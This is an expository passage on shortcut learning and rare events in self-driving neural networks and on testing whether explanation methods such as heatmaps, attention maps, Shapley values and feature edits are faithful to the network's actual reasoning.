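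Nguyen and colleagues measured how much this harms the learner's driving in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. They changed the teacher so that it ignored anything outside the learner's camera view, slowed down at night and in heavy rain, and kept larger safety margins. The teacher drove about as well as before. With the same network and amount of data, the learner's driving score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100 on routes of about two kilometres. The score combines progress with penalties for infractions. On very short routes, the score rose by just over one point.

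Their learner also used its directions as a shortcut. These were the coordinates of a target point further along the route, and in training the teacher's path nearly always led towards that point. When the target was in the next lane, the car steered hard at it and ignored the traffic in between. It also steered hard at targets inside obstacles. These failures happened in clear weather with little traffic, so poor visibility could not explain them.

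Earlier researchers had blamed the problem on a weak representation of the scene. Nguyen and colleagues found that it persisted with a stronger one, and traced it to the network receiving too little route information, too late in the calculation. Fixing both raised the score to 42.1, but the car then strayed from its route more often, because the shortcut that caused the bad behaviour had also been steering the car back whenever it drifted off.

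### Rare events

Some situations are so rare that the training data hardly constrain what a network will do in them. For *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Waymo's researchers searched 6.39 million miles of driving logs for unusual events such as cyclists losing control, animals or furniture on the road, and people directing traffic around roadworks. Automatic filters selected 6,888 miles, about 0.1% of the total, and human reviewers kept roughly 30% of those, or 0.03% of the original driving.

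The published dataset has 4,021 clips of 20 seconds each. Because there is often more than one sensible way to handle a hazard such as a sofa in the road, raters scored three possible paths for each test situation from 0 to 10. A planner whose path stays close to one of them gets that path's score, which drops quickly as the distance grows, to a minimum of 4. Among 19 planners submitted by research teams, those closest to the recorded path scored only slightly better under this system, and one of the closest had one of the lowest scores.

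The dataset is better than nuScenes for testing how planners handle unusual scenes. But its filters rely on categories that people chose in advance, and largely on Waymo's existing detectors to label the logs, so events that nobody anticipated or that the detectors missed are less likely to be included. Knowing about a category also doesn't ensure that cars can handle it. Construction zones were on the list a year before three Waymo cars drove into the freeway closure near San Francisco.

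In Waymo's own tests, training on the rare clips raised a simple planner's rating only slightly, from 7.14 to 7.22.

### Uneven detection

Gaps in the data can also make a network worse at detecting some things than others. In the driving data NVIDIA used for *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025), 84% of the recordings were from daytime, 9% from night and 7% from twilight, and only 5% had snow or ice on the road. These proportions are close to those of real driving, but with so few night recordings, mistakes made at night have little effect on an average across all the data.

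Suppose a detector misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 10% at night, and one pedestrian in ten in the test set appears at night. The overall miss rate is 2.8%, close to the daytime figure, even though the detector misses pedestrians five times as often at night. An overall rate can also hide a higher miss rate for children, wheelchair users or people with darker skin. An engineer can find the difference only if someone has labelled the test images by group, and a small group may have too few examples to give a reliable figure.

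Li and colleagues tested how conditions affect VAD by adding simulated bad weather to its camera images. Its overall detection score fell from 45.5 out of 100 to 41.7 in glare, 36.1 in snow, 34.3 in fog and 29.1 in rain. Its score for recognising the road map fell from 47.0 to 13.0 in rain. The detection scores combine all types of object, so the scores for pedestrians may be higher or lower than those for cars.

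A ship's camera system can have the same problem. If kayaks make up 2% of the labelled vessels in its test images, a detector that misses every kayak can still find 98% of the vessels. The display does not warn the officer on watch, because it shows a missed kayak as open water.

### Whether more data is the cure

Collecting more data would solve only part of the problem. In the red-light example, a thousand times as many frames would include 50,000 with the car first in the queue, from far more than three junctions. Memorising the buildings would then be much harder than responding to the light. But if the proportions stayed the same, a network that stops only for stopped cars would still score 95%.

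The best evidence for the reply comes from Waymo. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of models trained with increasing amounts of computation on about 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. The models then drove in simulation, where some of the other road users reacted to them. A run counted as a failure if the model caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human had. Failures fell along a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in computation removed about the same fraction of the remaining failures that more training could remove.

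This is strong evidence that scale improves driving, but it doesn't isolate the effect of data. In the best combinations, ten times the computation went with a model about four times larger and almost three times as much data. The models also received lists of road users and the state of the traffic lights instead of camera images, so they had fewer accidental cues to rely on. Engineers also can't learn from a falling number of failures what rule produces the remaining ones.

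Naumann and colleagues varied the amount of data more directly, from 16 to 8,192 hours, with a network that planned from camera images. Relative to its error after 16 hours, the smaller of their two networks followed the curve

error = 0.543 + 1.358 × (hours)^(−0.396)

At 8,192 hours this gives about 0.58, so by then more data had already brought nearly all the improvement it could. They estimated that improving by another 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, 3% about 29,000, and 5% about 273,000. A larger network reached the same accuracy with about 3,000 hours, so part of the limit came from the network's size. But when the models drove on two simulated motorways, the distance they covered before leaving the road stopped growing after 256 hours of data, at around one kilometre.

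Those tests were narrow, and a car that leaves an almost empty motorway after a kilometre is far from a commercial system. Naumann and colleagues attribute the plateau partly to imitation learning's well-known weakness at recovering from errors.

More data seems to weaken some shortcuts. When Roelofs and colleagues increased the training set from 10% to 100% of the available data, the effect of deleting irrelevant road users fell from 37.0% to 25.1% of the original error. Most of that improvement came by the halfway point, and going from 80% to 100% made little difference. Jeon and colleagues (2026) found that imitation models trained on more scenes got better at disregarding distant vehicles, but were still poor at identifying the vehicles that mattered for safety. The models' performance levelled off after about 20,000 nine-second scenes, which is very little data by Waymo's standards.

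The content of the training data seems to matter at least as much as the amount. Simulators can produce almost unlimited driving data, but Nguyen and colleagues' final planner still scored only 4.0 on long routes in a town it had not trained in, against 14.7 when the training data included that town. Reinforcement learning changes the data more usefully, because the data then include the consequences of the network's own choices. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, it led to far fewer collisions than imitation did, with at most 10,000 scenes. It would also remove the red-light shortcut, provided that the simulator sometimes puts the car first in the queue and the reward penalises running the light.

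Another approach is to give the network more to learn from each recording. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) argues that a model gains more from extra data when it is trained to predict how the scene will develop as well as what the driver did. But the problem persists in the newest models, which combine vision, language and driving. In *CausalDriveBench* (2026), the best of 13 models correctly answered 70.6% of questions about cause and effect in traffic, and four did worse than random guessing. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (November 2026) still describes shortcut learning as an open challenge.

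The easiest remedy is to deliberately break a particular correlation in the training data. Roelofs and colleagues randomly deleted some stationary road users during training, which made their model less sensitive to irrelevant traffic and reduced its ordinary prediction error by 9%. They could do this because they already suspected that parked cars were a problem. If nobody has noticed a shortcut, engineers first have to find out what the network is responding to.

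## What makes an explanation true of the network

An explanation is faithful if it correctly states what caused the network's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg drew this distinction for language software in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), but it applies just as well to driving.

Suppose two cars with different controllers approach a traffic cone at the edge of the lane and brake equally hard. The first brakes because of the cone, and the second because it wrongly detects a stopped car in a nearby shadow. A passenger in either car would accept the explanation "it braked for the cone", since a careful human driver might do the same. The explanation is plausible for both cars but true only of the first. If the cone were removed, the first car would drive on and the second would still brake, even though the road was empty. An engineer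 who believed the explanation would look for the second car's fault in how it handles cones, and wouldn't find it. This example is invented, but a road test of a planner that decides through named concepts came close to it.

A faithful explanation can sound absurd. For example, "The path bent right because the parked cars were missing" may be true of some of the models that Roelofs and colleagues tested.

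Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore measures only plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg add that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who already understood the network would not need the explanation. *SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much of a driving network's heatmap falls outside the lanes, vehicles and other things that matter for driving, and treats a large share as a sign that the network is faulty. But a heatmap may highlight the sky either because the network responds to the sky or because the heatmap is wrong.

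Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation simpler than the network leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail on some inputs. They recommend asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs. For example, the explanation "the car slows for cones" might be true by day but false on a wet night.

### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation covers one decision, such as why the car braked at a particular cone, and is what an accident investigator needs. A certifier needs a global explanation, which describes the controller's general behaviour, such as braking for any solid object in its lane. A global rule that fits 99% of a car's stops may still be wrong about the stop that caused a crash.

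A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a finished network. The alternative is to build the explanation into the decision. For example, one version of openpilot sets its target speed to the smallest of three values, so an engineer can find the reason for the speed by checking which value was smallest.

*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) trains a driving model on paths from a rule-based planner, together with reasons taken from the planner's record of its constraints, safety checks and scores. These reasons accurately describe how the planner chose its paths. The network learns to produce both the paths and the reasons, but it could still compute the paths in a way the reasons don't describe. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing like any other.

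Explanations can also be correlational or causal. If a group of units is active whenever the car brakes for a cone, their activity is correlated with the braking. To say that these units cause the braking is to say that changing them would change how the car brakes.

A cause can be necessary, sufficient or both. Take a controller that brakes fully for a cone, a barrier or both, so that

brake = min(1, cone + barrier)

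where each input is 1 if the object is present and 0 if not. With both present, neither is necessary, because the car still brakes if one disappears, but each is sufficient. With max(0, a + b − 1), the unit that brakes only when something is in the lane and the car is closing on it fast, it is the other way round: both conditions are necessary and neither is sufficient. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) links the two kinds of cause to different jobs. Engineers who want to reproduce a failure need a sufficient set of causes, and those who want to prevent it need a necessary one.

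The answer also depends on the alternative the questioner has in mind. The cone may explain why the car braked instead of carrying on, but a lorry in the next lane may better explain why it braked instead of steering around the cone. In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) answered such questions exactly for a simulated car that chose its actions from a table of learned values, not with a neural network. At one junction, the value for braking and steering left was 6.14 points higher than the value for accelerating straight ahead. In training episode 435, accelerating straight ahead in the same situation had taken the car off the road, which lowered that action's value from 41.65 to 32.53. When they replayed the training log without that event, accelerating straight ahead had the higher value, by 1.49 points.

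The replay was exact because each update changed a single entry in the table. In a neural network, each training example changes weights that also affect the output in many other situations, so engineers would have to retrain the network to do the same.

### Five roles in automated driving

Kuznietsov and colleagues reviewed 84 papers and found five roles for explanation methods.

- **Interpretable design** makes the decision process itself readable, for example as a decision tree that chooses between named manoeuvres.
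- **Surrogate models** are simpler models that imitate an opaque controller so that people can study the imitation.
- **Interpretable monitoring** uses a readable model to check the controller's output while the car drives, such as a set of rules that flags a lane change as unsafe.
- **Auxiliary explanations** are extra outputs that the network's own computation makes available, and most of them are heatmaps.
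- **Interpretable validation** generates difficult behaviour by other road users for tests, in a form that lets engineers read what made the controller fail.

Kuznietsov and colleagues consider auxiliary explanations easy to produce but usually not informative enough to improve safety. A monitor can improve safety by blocking a dangerous lane change, but this doesn't explain why the network proposed it.

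An explanation of a neural network needs testing, but researchers cannot compare it directly with the network's true reasons, so they use indirect tests. These tests rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that their results can differ between tasks and models.

### Removing the cited input

An engineer can test the explanation "it braked for the cone" by erasing the cone from the camera images, running the same network again and comparing the resulting path with the original. If the explanation ranks many parts of the image, the engineer can remove them one at a time, most important first, and record how quickly the output changes. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) calls this incremental deletion. The usual control is to remove random parts of the same size, since almost any change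 to an image will alter the path a little.

Erasing an object cleanly from an image is difficult. If the engineer covers the cone with a grey patch, the network receives an image unlike any in its training data and may brake because of the patch. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) lists this problem and also notes that the shape of the patch can reveal what it covers.

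*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful test of driving models that write out reasons for their paths. The researchers used an image-generating model to erase the object each driving model cited and fill in a realistic background, in every camera view and frame where the object was visible. They also removed its shadows, reflections and glare, and discarded a scene if traces remained, such as the red glow of a deleted car's tail lights. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras completely.

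Removing the inputs an explanation cites can leave images unlike any the network has seen. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) deals with this by retraining the network on the altered images. But as *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) points out, the result then describes the retrained network, not the one in the car.

Neither version handles redundant causes well. If the cone or the barrier alone would make the car brake, erasing the cone changes nothing, and the engineer may wrongly conclude that the cone played no part. Erasing both would reveal the mistake, but only if the engineer thought to try it.

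### Randomising the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test that changes the network instead of the image. The researchers first produced a heatmap for a trained network. They then replaced the network's weights with random values one layer after another, starting from the output, and produced a new heatmap after each layer. They measured how similar each new heatmap was to the original, for example by correlating the pixels' importance rankings.

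A controller with random weights has learned nothing about cones. If its heatmap still highlights the cone, the highlighting comes from the image or the network's architecture, so the same highlighting in the trained controller's heatmap is no evidence that the trained controller responded to the cone. In a related test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a second network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and checked whether its heatmaps differed from those of the network trained on the correct labels.

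"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" measured the similarity between heatmaps because they are easy to misjudge by eye. An edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a network or training, produced pictures strikingly similar to some heatmaps. Such a program could draw a neat outline of a cone, which would look like a good explanation for braking at the cone.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed that a useless method can pass this test. Random noise gets excellent results because two noise maps never resemble each other. The paper also showed that a faithful heatmap should stay partly the same when the later layers are randomized. If the early layers, which keep their trained weights, do not respond to a patch of empty road, no later layer can respond to it either, so that patch should score close to zero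 before and after randomization.

The choice of images also affects whether a method passes. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), a method that had failed the original test passed when each image contained two objects and only one of them determined the correct answer.

Randomised networks are also a useful control for other methods. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper collects reports that heatmaps, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

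### Changing an internal feature

Engineers can also change what the network represents and see whether the path changes. Suppose that in a layer with activations h, a direction d of length 1 represents "car ahead". The feature's current value is h · d, its read-out before any negative result is replaced with zero. To set the value to t, the engineer replaces h with

h′ = h + (t − h · d) d

and lets the remaining layers run as usual. Setting "car ahead" to its normal value for an empty road should release the brake in the car that detected a stopped car in a shadow, but not in the car that braked for the cone.

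This can settle cases that erasing the cone cannot. Suppose a third controller mistakes the cone itself for a stopped car. Erasing the cone makes the controller release the brake, so "it braked for the cone" is true of the image, but that explanation leaves out the faulty detection an engineer would need to fix.

| Why the car brakes | After erasing the cone | After turning off "car ahead" |
|---|---|---|
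| It detects the cone | Drives on | Still brakes |
| It detects a stopped car in a shadow | Still brakes | Drives on |
| It detects the cone as a stopped car | Drives on | Drives on |

The engineer first has to find the right direction, and even then the edit may produce activations that no real scene would. In the two-unit layer that represents pedestrians, stop signs and wet roads, a scene with a pedestrian and a stop sign gives (0.5, 0.87). Setting the pedestrian value to 0 gives (0, 0.87), but a real scene with only the stop sign gives (−0.5, 0.87). After the edit, the stop-sign read-out is 0.75 instead of 1, and no combination of the three features would produce the edited activations.

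Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common editing methods produced unnatural activations. These can be harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but they can also activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that has no effect in normal use. The edit might then release the brake through a mechanism that the controller never uses on the road, and the engineer would mistake this for confirmation of the explanation.

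Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in language models to test whether researchers could detect such false confirmations. On one of their two tasks, two common measures of how unnatural the edited activations were did worse than guessing. Their own detector worked well when the pathway pushed individual units outside their normal range, but was unreliable when every unit stayed within it. In unmodified models from two of the three families they tested, the detector flagged at most 0.8% of successful edits. Hidden pathways may be rare in those models, or they may be the kind the detector misses.

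### Predicting what the controller will do

Someone who understands why a car brakes should be better at predicting when it will brake. To test this, researchers can show people some of a controller's decisions, give explanations to only half the people, and ask everyone what the controller will do in new scenes. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes this test from counterfactual simulation, in which people predict how the output would change if the input were altered. People told "it braked for the cone" would expect both of the original cars to drive on without the cone, and would be wrong about one of them.

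People may also predict well without using the explanation, because anyone who can drive expects a car to stop at a red light. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues found this problem in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), where language models, instead of people, predicted the outputs of text classifiers. The classifiers were right in half of the test cases, so a language model that always gave the correct label would have scored 0.5. On several datasets, the language models scored above 0.7 without any explanations or examples of the classifiers' behaviour, and explanations usually added little.

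Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the network's errors in such tests. For a driving controller, that would mean more scenes in which it brakes for shadows.

A bad explanation can make predictions worse. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), language models trained to explain their own behaviour gave confident, specific explanations that were often wrong. These explanations helped weaker models predict the behaviour but misled stronger ones.

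An explanation that helps users make better predictions is not necessarily faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, although the highlighted text had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Similarly, a dashboard would help a safety driver if it showed a neat outline of a cone when the controller was right and a blur when it was wrong, even if the controller had never responded to a cone.

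## Heatmaps and other scores for parts of the input

An attribution method gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to the network's output. When the input is a camera image, engineers usually draw the scores over it as a heatmap.

These methods explain one number at a time, written f(x) for an input x. For a steering network, that number is the steering angle. A planner outputs a whole path, so an engineer has to choose one number to explain, such as the planned speed two seconds ahead. The choice matters because a row of parked cars may affect the planned steering a lot and the planned speed hardly at all.

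### Methods based on gradients

Gradient saliency measures how much the output would change if a pixel became very slightly brighter. The score of pixel i is

s_i = |∂f/∂x_i|

Backpropagation can calculate this for every pixel at once, so the method is fast. It assumes that the effect of a tiny change is a good guide to importance, which is wrong when the output has levelled off. If a car is already braking as hard as it can, making a pedestrian slightly more visible doesn't change the output, so the pedestrian scores zero.

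Integrated Gradients avoids this by comparing the image with a baseline x′, often a completely black image. It fades the real image in from the baseline and averages the gradient along the way:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂x_i dt

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference in output between the image and the baseline. The method assumes that the baseline represents an empty scene, which is doubtful for a black image. With a black baseline, a black pixel scores zero because x_i − x′_i is zero, so an unlit lorry at night may hardly show up on the heatmap even if the car brakes for it.

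*TuringPAI* (2026) uses Integrated Gradients to compare two versions of a driving model during left turns by day and by night. One version's heatmaps tend to concentrate more on key objects and less on the sky and buildings. The comparison is by eye and covers a few scenes, so it is evidence that the heatmaps look sensible, but not that the car's path depends on those objects.

Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, which applies small grids of weights across the whole image. Its output is a stack of coarse maps, each recording where some pattern appears. Grad-CAM gives map Aᵏ a weight α_k, the average of ∂f/∂Aᵏ over all its cells, and then calculates

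heatmap = max(0, Σ_k α_k Aᵏ)

It assumes that each cell still corresponds to a place in the image and that one weight per map is enough. The heatmap is blurry because each cell covers many pixels. If the last layer has 10 by 20 cells and the image has 80 by 160 pixels, each cell covers a block of 64 pixels. The max(0, ·) also removes anything that lowered the output. If positive numbers mean steering right, the standard heatmap leaves out whatever made the network steer left.

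*An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model* (Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues, 2026) uses Grad-CAM to produce heatmaps for a network that outputs both an action and reasons for it. The heatmaps weight the two outputs equally, so a highlighted road sign may have affected only the stated reason and not the action. The paper illustrates the method with a handful of selected images.

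### Dividing the output among its causes

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and works backwards. It divides the output among the units that produced it, then divides each unit's share among that unit's inputs. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, give the basic rule as

R_i = (z_i w_i / Σ_j z_j w_j) × R_out

where z_i is the activation of input i, w_i is its weight and R_out is the share to be divided. The fractions add up to 1, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. LRP assumes that an input's fraction of the weighted sum is also its fraction of the responsibility. This gives strange results when inputs nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 5 and −4 to a sum of 1, the rule gives one of them five times the unit's whole share. Practical versions modify the rule to keep such numbers under control.

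Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. SHAP is a popular family of methods for estimating them in machine learning. Imagine revealing the parts of a scene one at a time and noting how much the output changes when each part appears. A part's Shapley value is its average effect over all possible orders:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

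Here n is the number of parts, S runs over every set of parts that leaves out part i, and v(S) is the output when only the parts in S are visible.

A scene with 20 objects has about a million such sets, so SHAP methods usually test only a sample. *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (2025) describes a version that hides whole objects instead of pixels and takes less than a minute per image. However, this version explains a model's text answers, not a planned path.

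Shapley values rely on the input still making sense when some of its parts are hidden. That can fail even for a ship's controller that takes only a short list of named numbers. Suppose another vessel is 300 metres away and will reach its closest point in 40 seconds. If the method hides the distance by replacing it with an average of five kilometres, the controller receives an encounter that no ship is fast enough to produce.

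### A pedestrian and brake lights

Suppose a controller brakes if it sees a pedestrian or the brake lights of the car ahead:

brake = min(1, pedestrian + brake lights)

Both cues are present in this scene, so both inputs are 1. As with the cone and the barrier, hiding either one alone does not change the output. Occlusion scores each part by how much the output changes when only that part is hidden, so it gives both inputs a score of 0.

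The Shapley calculation starts with neither the pedestrian nor the lights visible. If the pedestrian appears first, the braking goes from 0 to 1, and the lights then add nothing. In the other order, the lights add 1 and the pedestrian adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives each a score of 0.5.

Both results are correct, but they answer different questions. An accident investigator can use occlusion to check whether the car would have braked without the pedestrian. It would have, so the pedestrian scores 0, but that does not mean the controller ignored the pedestrian. Shapley values divide the credit for the braking between the two cues, compared with a scene that had neither.

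The Shapley values can mislead too. If the controller braked only when both cues were present, hiding either would release the brake, so occlusion would give each a score of 1. The Shapley values would still be 0.5 each, so an engineer who saw only those values could not tell whether removing the pedestrian would have made any difference.

| Method | Score for each cue if either is enough | Score for each cue if both are needed |
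|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, starting from neither cue | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LRP, basic rule | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An engineer who calculates one score from each group can tell the two controllers apart.

### NVIDIA's test of its steering network

NVIDIA's engineers wanted to see which parts of the road image influenced their 2016 steering network, by then called PilotNet. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) describes their method, VisualBackProp, which was fast enough to run in the test car. The method averages all the maps in each convolutional layer into one. It then enlarges the averaged map from the last convolutional layer to the size of the one before, multiplies the two, and repeats this layer by layer back to the image.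 A region scores highly only if the activations there are strong in every layer.

The heatmaps highlighted lane markings and the lower edges of cars. On roads without markings, they highlighted parked cars or grass at the roadside. They also highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle, although the team believed the training data contained nothing like it.

However, VisualBackProp does not use the final three layers, which turn the maps into a steering command. The heatmap would therefore still highlight a car that strongly activated the earlier layers, even if the car had no effect on the steering command.

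The team therefore tested whether the highlighted regions controlled the steering. In 200 images, they widened these regions by 30 pixels and shifted them sideways while leaving the rest of the image in place. The steering changed almost as much as when they shifted the whole image. Shifting only the background had a much smaller effect.

This is good evidence that the highlighted regions, taken together, mattered for steering. It is weaker evidence about any single object, because a heatmap that was right about the lane markings but wrong about a bush could have passed the test. The team also did not report shifting random regions of the same size for comparison, and widening the highlighted regions made the test easier to pass.

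### Attention maps

Many networks contain a calculation called attention, which decides how much weight to give each location in the image. The network computes a score e_i for each location and converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

a_i = exp(e_i) / Σ_j exp(e_j)

It then usually passes on the weighted sum Σ a_i v_i, where v_i is the information from location i. The network already computes the weights a_i, so drawing them as a heatmap takes almost no extra computation.

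Reading that heatmap as an explanation assumes that a large weight means a large influence, which isn't always true. If a patch of sky has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0, and a pedestrian has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 10, the whole weighted sum comes from the pedestrian.

In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) measured how often attention was misleading in a steering network. They used about 16 hours of driving video and found that the network steered about as accurately with attention as without it. They then grouped the highlighted areas of each heatmap into blobs, blacked out one blob at a time in the image, and removed the blob from the heatmap if the steering prediction didn't get worse. This removed 62% of the blobs in one dataset and 58% in another.

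Kim and Canny explain that attention has to select anything that might matter before later layers can determine whether it does. For example, the network might attend to trees because they stand where road signs often do. But some of the discarded blobs may have mattered, because blacking out one blob at a time is a form of occlusion. In the earlier example, it would discard both the pedestrian and the brake lights.

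Attention can also be too diffuse to help. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) reports that adding ordinary attention to ChauffeurNet, a Waymo planner, produced "vague and verbose attention maps".

More recent results support attention more strongly as an explanation. In *VLG-Drive*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a planner that chooses a path by attending to a grid of cells from three cameras. Replacing the 5% of cells that received the most attention with an average cell from the same camera moved the planned path by 0.717 metres on average, compared with 0.066 metres for the same number of random cells and less than a millimetre for the 5% that received the least attention. The attention also followed the route. Before left turns, 37% of it was on the front-left camera and 24% on the front-right, while before right turns the figures were 15% and 33%.

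The test covered only 12 scenes, but it included a random comparison, which NVIDIA's lacked. It shows that the planner relies on the cells it attends to most, but not necessarily on the objects visible there. A large vision-language model processes the whole image before the planner reads the cells, so a cell over the road may contain information about a traffic light elsewhere.

In *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models*, Prasad, Ullrich and Graichen (2026) increased attention instead of removing it. In Alpamayo-R1, an early model in NVIDIA's Alpamayo series, they raised the scores e_i of the image cells showing the vehicle ahead by up to 4, which multiplies exp(e_i) by up to about 55. Across 50 simulated lane changes, the largest increase moved the path by about 17 centimetres on average, often towards the other vehicle.

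The effect also depended on which layers were changed. In five of the scenes, changing the first eight layers moved the path by 2 centimetres and changing all 36 moved it by 68 centimetres, so a heatmap drawn from an early layer might show attention that hardly affects the path. Prasad and colleagues did not try the same increase on a patch of background, and they acknowledge that they therefore cannot claim the path responded to the vehicle itself.

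### Scoring objects and regions by removing them

In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) applied occlusion to whole objects. They used an image-generating model to erase about 3,000 objects, one at a time, from 210 nuScenes street scenes, and measured how far each removal moved the path planned by Alpamayo 1. On average, removing a traffic light moved the path by 0.48 metres, a person by 0.46 and a car by 0.35. Removing a red light had a much larger effect than removing a green one.

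The averages look reasonable, but the results for individual scenes often do not. In one scene, the most influential object was one that the object detector had labelled a tennis racket. Only about 6% of the objects kept the same rank across three runs with different random seeds.

Panda and colleagues suggest that the model combines several cues. A person on a crossing and two red lights are all reasons for the car to stop, so removing one may change little, as in the pedestrian and brake-light example. Randomness in the model is another possible cause. Prasad and colleagues found that changing only the random seed moved Alpamayo-R1's path by 3.23 metres on average, far more than removing an object typically did. Panda and colleagues averaged several paths to reduce this noise, but the ranks were still unstable, so much of it probably remained. They also gave the model a single still image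 from the front camera and blanked the other cameras, so it was not working under normal conditions.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, deal with redundant cues by testing each set of image regions S in two ways. They measure how close the path stays to the original when only S is visible, and how far it moves when S is hidden:

F(S) = −λ₁ ‖path with only S − original path‖ + λ₂ ‖path without S − original path‖

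The method adds regions to S one at a time and scores each by how much it increases F. In the earlier example, with braking in place of the path and both λs set to 1, the pedestrian and the brake lights each score 1. The first cue added scores 1 because it is enough to restore the braking, and the second scores 1 because the controller no longer brakes when both are hidden.

Yang and colleagues then tested whether the heatmaps could warn of bad plans. They ran three planners on recorded scenes and measured how concentrated each heatmap was, on the theory that relying on a small part of the view is risky. Given one plan that would hit something and one that would not, a score based on these measurements ranked the colliding plan as riskier about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A score based on the number and layout of nearby objects did so 55% to 64% of the time.

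A heatmap can therefore be useful without anyone interpreting it. But calculating one took three to 21 minutes, depending on the planner, which is too slow to warn a safety driver. The tests also used recordings, so it is unknown whether the score would predict collisions when the planner is driving.

### Heatmaps that survive random weights

When Adebayo and colleagues ran their randomisation test on image classifiers, gradient saliency and Grad-CAM passed because their heatmaps changed once the weights were random. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of gradient saliency that discards negative values as it works back through the network, failed because its heatmaps hardly changed when the later layers were random. Integrated Gradients had mixed results. The outline of the object often remained visible in its heatmaps, partly because the formula multiplies each gradient by the difference between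 the pixel and the baseline.

Grad-CAM has passed such tests, but passing rules out only one way for a heatmap to be wrong. Hosseini Azad and colleagues therefore go too far when they cite these results as proof that Grad-CAM provides "true interpretability".

VisualBackProp would fail part of this test by design. It never uses PilotNet's three final layers, so its heatmap would be exactly the same if they had random weights. Binder and colleagues' defence is that a faithful heatmap should stay partly the same when later layers change, but that does not justify a heatmap that cannot change at all. The heatmaps do depend on the convolutional layers. *VisualBackProp* (2016) shows them gradually settling on lane markings as a steering network trains. The evidence for the final layers comes from NVIDIA's experiment with shifted pixels.

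### Where the network looked, but not what it found

A heatmap can highlight a parked car without showing whether the network treated it as an obstacle, as the edge of the road or as a sign that the street is residential. Bojarski and colleagues took the highlighting to mean that the network treated parked cars as road edges. This is plausible, but the heatmap would have looked the same under the other two interpretations.

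Heatmaps cannot highlight influences that have no particular location in the image. Motzkus and Bernhard point out that a network may respond to lighting, weather or the layout of the whole scene. It may also respond to an input outside the image, such as the car's own speed. Li and colleagues found that the speed reading affected VAD's path far more than the camera images did, yet a heatmap of those images would still have highlighted some part of them. Engineers can reduce this problem by scoring the speed reading alongside the pixels.

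Sometimes an engineer only needs to know which parts of the input affect the output. Motzkus and Bernhard found no measurable gradient from the output of a planner called iPad to its rear camera, and removing that camera did not change the internal features they had extracted. The planner had apparently learned to plan without it. To find out what a network detected at a highlighted place, engineers can apply attribution to the network's internal features instead of the input pixels.

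*Learning to Explain While Planning* (Ye, Lv and colleagues, 2026) assigns scores to driving rules. It expresses six rules, including collision avoidance and the speed limit, as formulas that give a path a penalty J for breaking them. A rule's score depends on the size of the gradient of J with respect to the path, which measures how sharply J changes as the path changes. The planner's display could then show "collision avoidance: high", which is easier to understand than a red patch on an image.

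But these scores describe the finished path, not how the network arrived at it. If the car swerves around a cyclist and leaves plenty of room, the collision rule's cost and its gradient are both close to zero. The rule then gets a low score, even though the car swerved to avoid the cyclist.

### When a high score means that nothing is wrong

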